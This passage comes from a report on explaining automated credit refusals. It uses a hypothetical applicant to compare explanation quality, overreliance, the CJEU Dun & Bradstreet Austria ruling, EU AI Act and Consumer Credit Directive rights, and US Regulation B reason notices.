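Both readings can be true, since the same explanation can persuade a reader who skims it and help one who checks it. How often people check remains uncertain. A direct test would give two groups of loan officers the same explanations but show only one group the payslips and bank statements. If explanations help by making checks possible, they should lead only the officers with the documents to reject more wrong advice. If they lead both groups to follow more wrong advice, persuasion is the stronger effect.

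### Why reliance is an imperfect test of an explanation

An explanation can meet all three criteria and still lead to overreliance, so appropriate reliance should not be the final test of a good explanation, even though it measures behaviour and has a clear right answer. Suppose Ana would have repaid her loan, but the model recommends refusing it. The explanation is that her income is too low, her debt too high and her time in the job too short. The loan officer asked for the model's reasons, understands them, and forms no false belief about how the model works. She also finds the reasons sensible, so she follows the wrong advice and refuses the loan.

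The explanation accurately described how the model reached its wrong conclusion about Ana. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the same point about language models, whose explanation of a wrong answer may faithfully describe the reasoning behind it. When that reasoning is plausible, a faithful explanation can be as convincing as an invented one. Researchers who measured only reliance could not distinguish this case from one in which a provider intended to deceive.

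A bad explanation can also produce good decisions. If the lender's software wrongly gave Ana's postcode as the reason, the officer might reject the recommendation in disgust and approve the loan. The officer's decision would count as appropriate reliance, even though she would now have a false belief about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlighted punctuation whenever its output was wrong, would also improve reliance through bad explanations.

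People can also rely almost equally on explanations that have very different connections to the model. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 75 per cent of right answers when shown R1's own chain of thought and 74 per cent when shown an argument that another model had written afterwards. They called the argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0 per cent of responses, against 56.5 per cent for the chain of thought, even though the model that wrote the argument had not produced the answer.

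The measure of reliance doesn't apply to some readers of explanations. Ana gets a decision rather than advice she could accept or reject, so the lender can only examine what she believes and what she does next.

Overreliance is still worth investigating, because it may come from a false belief. If fluent explanations convince the officer that the model is nearly always right, when it is right 80 per cent of the time, they have misled her about the system. The lender can check for this by asking officers, with and without explanations, how many of the model's last 100 recommendations they think were right. If the explanations have inflated their estimates, the lender could tell officers the model's error rate and which applicants it tends to misjudge. Blanchard and colleagues found that such specific information looks more promising than general warnings. Descriptions of where a system tends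 to fail helped people detect errors in three tasks, while a standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

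## A case where the law requires all three: reasons for refusing credit

So far, Ana's lender has been free to explain its refusal however it liked, but real applicants who are refused credit in the EU or the US have a legal right to reasons. In both places, the rules require these reasons to be relevant, understandable and true to the decision. They do much less to prevent a true reason from misleading the applicant.

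### A refused phone contract in Vienna

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case of a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-checking company, found her not creditworthy. CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes about them without human involvement.

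The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had not told CK enough for her to understand how it had arrived at the score. The company gave her no more information, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that she had already received enough. CK went to court again.

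The Vienna court needed to know what the company had to disclose, so it appointed an expert. The expert asked for CK's data, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, the ranges of data that received the same value, and the mathematical formula. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's account.

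If Ana's lender followed the company's example, it would tell her, "We gave equal weight to your income, debt and job tenure." She couldn't act on that, and it would be false, because the model has no weights. If the lender followed the expert's approach, it would give her the rule and a year of other people's results. Few applicants could use all of that, but someone could check it to see whether the lender had told the truth.

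### What the Court required

The CJEU first compared how translations of the GDPR express "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions emphasise usefulness and the Romanian version emphasises relevance, while the German and English words can also suggest that the information is intelligible. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another. "Meaningful" therefore covers both relevance and comprehensibility, as it does in NIST's principles.

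The ruling's main phrases correspond closely to three of the properties in this report's terms:

| Phrase in the ruling | Property | What it excludes in CK's case |
|---|---|---|
| "relevant information" | relevance | facts that would not help her understand or contest the assessment |
| "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible" | comprehensibility | a complex formula with no explanation |
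| "procedure and principles actually applied" | faithfulness | an account of a different calculation from the one behind the refusal |

The Court rejected both a bare formula and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also held that a company must explain its system even if the system is complicated. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used. For credit profiles, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

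Relevance here depends on the main purpose of the right, which the Court held is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. The values the lender used are therefore especially important for Ana. Advice on how to qualify next time would also be useful, but the Court did not emphasise that purpose.

Under the judgment, CK's general right to see her personal data covers whether the company had the right data about her. Whether its explanation matched the actual assessment is a separate question, covered by the right to meaningful information. The company therefore had to explain how it had reached the result that led to the refusal, and why that result differed from the score it had sent her.

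The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself, because it worried that companies could otherwise give false information. The CJEU required the company to explain what it actually did, but did not require that CK be able to test that explanation.

The ruling on trade secrets provides another way to check an explanation. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An official who sees the formula can compare it with the explanation, given enough time and expertise. The ruling also means that Austria cannot keep a law that generally denies people access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

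None of this directly prevents a company from misleading someone with true statements. Following the suggestion about different data could even lead to the problem described earlier, where Ana hears about one counterfactual, finds it out of reach and gives up. A lender could follow it more helpfully by telling her that a higher income alone would not have changed the result.

### Newer European rights

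The GDPR right in CK's case applies to fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, so it could also apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

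It is less clear whether Ana could already use this right. In July 2026 the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the main obligations for systems like her lender's to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The official text on EUR-Lex does not postpone Article 86, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 applies to it.

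However, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is among the postponed provisions. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender could use either point to argue that it does not yet owe Ana an explanation under Article 86, though it is uncertain whether this would succeed.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive may help her sooner. Under it, a consumer can ask for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can also express a view and ask the lender to review the decision, according to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*. Member states must apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023). The duty to explain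 applies even if the processing is only partly automated, so a lender could not avoid it by having an employee approve the model's output.

### Principal reasons in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A federal rule called Regulation B sets out the details. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

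Regulation B requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. The lender cannot just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low. "Failed gate one" would therefore not meet the requirement, and it would also be unclear to Ana.

Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, even if the applicant cannot see what that factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with repaying a loan. This requirement puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility, since a more familiar reason would often sound better.

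The regulation sets no maximum number of reasons, but in the same commentary the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. It cites no experiment to support this guideline, and the right number presumably depends on how complicated the reasons are. Ana's three failed tests are within the guideline.

A lender also need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Such a notice is a rationale, without thresholds or an explanation of how the factors combine.

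Some lenders must also report the main factors that lowered an applicant's credit score. Under the commentary, this list is not a substitute for the reasons for refusal. The two differ in relevance, because Ana could learn why a credit agency gave her a low score without learning why this lender turned her down.

The CFPB gave more detailed advice about algorithms in two circulars, which it withdrew on 12 May 2025 (listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*). The first, from 2022, confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), warned lenders not to tick the closest item on a sample form if it did not describe the real reason. If a lender using an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate.

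The withdrawal did not remove the duty. The circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements, whereas Regulation B and its commentary remain in force. In April 2026 the CFPB changed other parts of the regulation. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the main change ended the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results even if nobody intended to discriminate. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the duty to notify applicants of the reasons survived.

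### How a lender can choose the principal reasons

Someone still has to decide which reasons are the principal ones, and the commentary accepts several ways of doing this for scoring systems. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of applicants who only just passed, and picks the factors with the largest shortfalls. Another uses the average of all applicants.

Ana's model does not award points, but counting a passed test as 1 and a failed test as 0 shows how the methods can differ. Suppose applicants are equally likely to pass or fail each test. Those who only just qualify pass the income test and exactly one of the other two, so they average 1 for income and 1/2 each for debt and tenure. Ana scored 0 on all three, so compared with them her largest shortfall is on income. The average among all applicants is 1/2 on every test, so compared with them her three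 shortfalls are equal. A lender giving only one reason would have to name income under the first method, but could choose any of the three under the second.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a more elaborate method that Nair and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed for machine-learning models. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The method has three steps:

1. Group related features into factors that make sense to an applicant. Several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history".
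2. Choose an approved reference applicant, and use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors.
3. Name the factors with the largest contributions in the notice.

The second step is the same calculation as for Ana in the first section. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the resulting choice is also the best one under one test of faithfulness, which they express in their framework of comparisons, assessment rule and aggregation rule. The test replaces the applicant's values for groups of factors with the reference applicant's values. A notice does well if the predicted risk tends to fall more when the group contains more of the factors the notice names. Shanklin and colleagues then ask whether the legal setting gives a reason to prefer this test.

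They find good support for using a reference applicant close to the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and the commentary's first method also compares applicants with those who barely passed. Notices are also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, and a comparison with an unusually strong applicant is less useful for that. The bank's method allows a reference near the line, although its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

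Ana's case suggests that this advice is incomplete, because two quite different applicants can both be close to the cutoff for approval. The table shows how each factor's contribution to her refusal changes with the reference.

| Reference applicant | Income | Debt | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| earns 4,000, owes 5,000, eight years in the job | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| earns 3,000, owes 10,000, two years in the job | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
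| earns 3,000, owes 12,000, five years in the job | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Using either borderline applicant as the reference leaves one of the tests she failed out of the explanation. The lender would tell her about income and debt, or about income and tenure, depending on which applicant it picked. Each notice would accurately describe one way to qualify but omit the other.

Shanklin and colleagues find that the law leaves a different choice open, namely how to treat factors that only matter together. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the predicted risk by 4 points when they occur together, and by nothing separately. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. (The points are log-odds, a scale on which higher numbers mean a greater chance of default.)

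| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Fixing both would lower the risk by 5.5 points, but fixing missed payments and credit use would lower it by 7. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

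Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If a model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either factor. Ana's factors would all score zero for the same reason.

Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't recommend a replacement. They conclude that a bank using Shapley values has to justify letting the values' method of dividing joint effects decide which reasons an applicant sees. The law doesn't require that ranking, because a notice names factors without stating how much each contributed. This seems right, and it leaves lenders a lot of discretion. Two lenders could use the same model, follow the commentary and send the same applicant different reasons.

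### Ana's two notices

Under Regulation B, a lender with Ana's model could write:

"We have refused your application for credit. The principal reasons are your income, the amount you already owe and your length of employment."

A real notice would also include standard wording about discrimination. The sample form's reason "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would be inaccurate here, because the model compares Ana's income with a fixed threshold regardless of the size of the loan. That wording might lead her to apply for a smaller loan and be refused again.

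The notice is relevant if Ana wants to know which of her details to check for errors. It helps much less if she wants to qualify, because it gives no thresholds. She can understand every word, but she can't tell how the three factors combine. In the prediction test from the section on comprehensibility, she might assume that she has to fix all three and predict a refusal after every change. Or she might assume that fixing any one is enough and predict an approval every time. Either way she would get two of the four cases right, the same as the reader who had no explanation.

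The notice is faithful because the model used all three factors and she failed on each. It is also less likely than the income letter to make her rely on a raise, though she could still make that mistake.

For a fully automated refusal in the EU, the lender could send this:

"Our computer system refused your application. It used your monthly income (2,800 euros), your debt (12,000 euros) and your time in your current job (two years). It did not use your postcode. To get the loan, you would have needed a monthly income of at least 3,000 euros. You would also have needed either a debt of no more than 10,000 euros or at least five years in your job. If any of these details are wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can ask one of our staff to review it."

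This notice is more relevant because it answers Ana's questions about errors, her next application and her postcode. It takes longer to read, and the combination of "also" and "either" could still confuse someone, so the lender should test it on applicants. A reader who understands it would predict all four cases correctly. The notice states the model's full rule and would not have led Ana to negotiate a useless raise. It could still mislead her if the lender later changed its thresholds, but one more sentence could prevent that.

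The two notices differ more than the laws do, because the European notice goes beyond what the CJEU clearly requires. The passages of Regulation B discussed here would not stop a US lender from sending the same notice. The American rules also have a practical advantage, since the lender must tell every refused applicant the reasons or how to get them, while CK had to ask for her explanation and then spend years in court.

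A lender that wanted to disclose as little as possible could try to give Ana a worse explanation under either system. In the US, it could name only her income, on the grounds that her income alone guaranteed a refusal, and she could end up negotiating the same useless raise. Under the commentary, lenders must disclose the specific factor when one factor triggers an automatic denial, and whether her debt and tenure were also "principal" reasons is open to argument. In the EU, the lender could give her a single counterfactual and rely on the Court's remark about different data, which could make her give up too soon.
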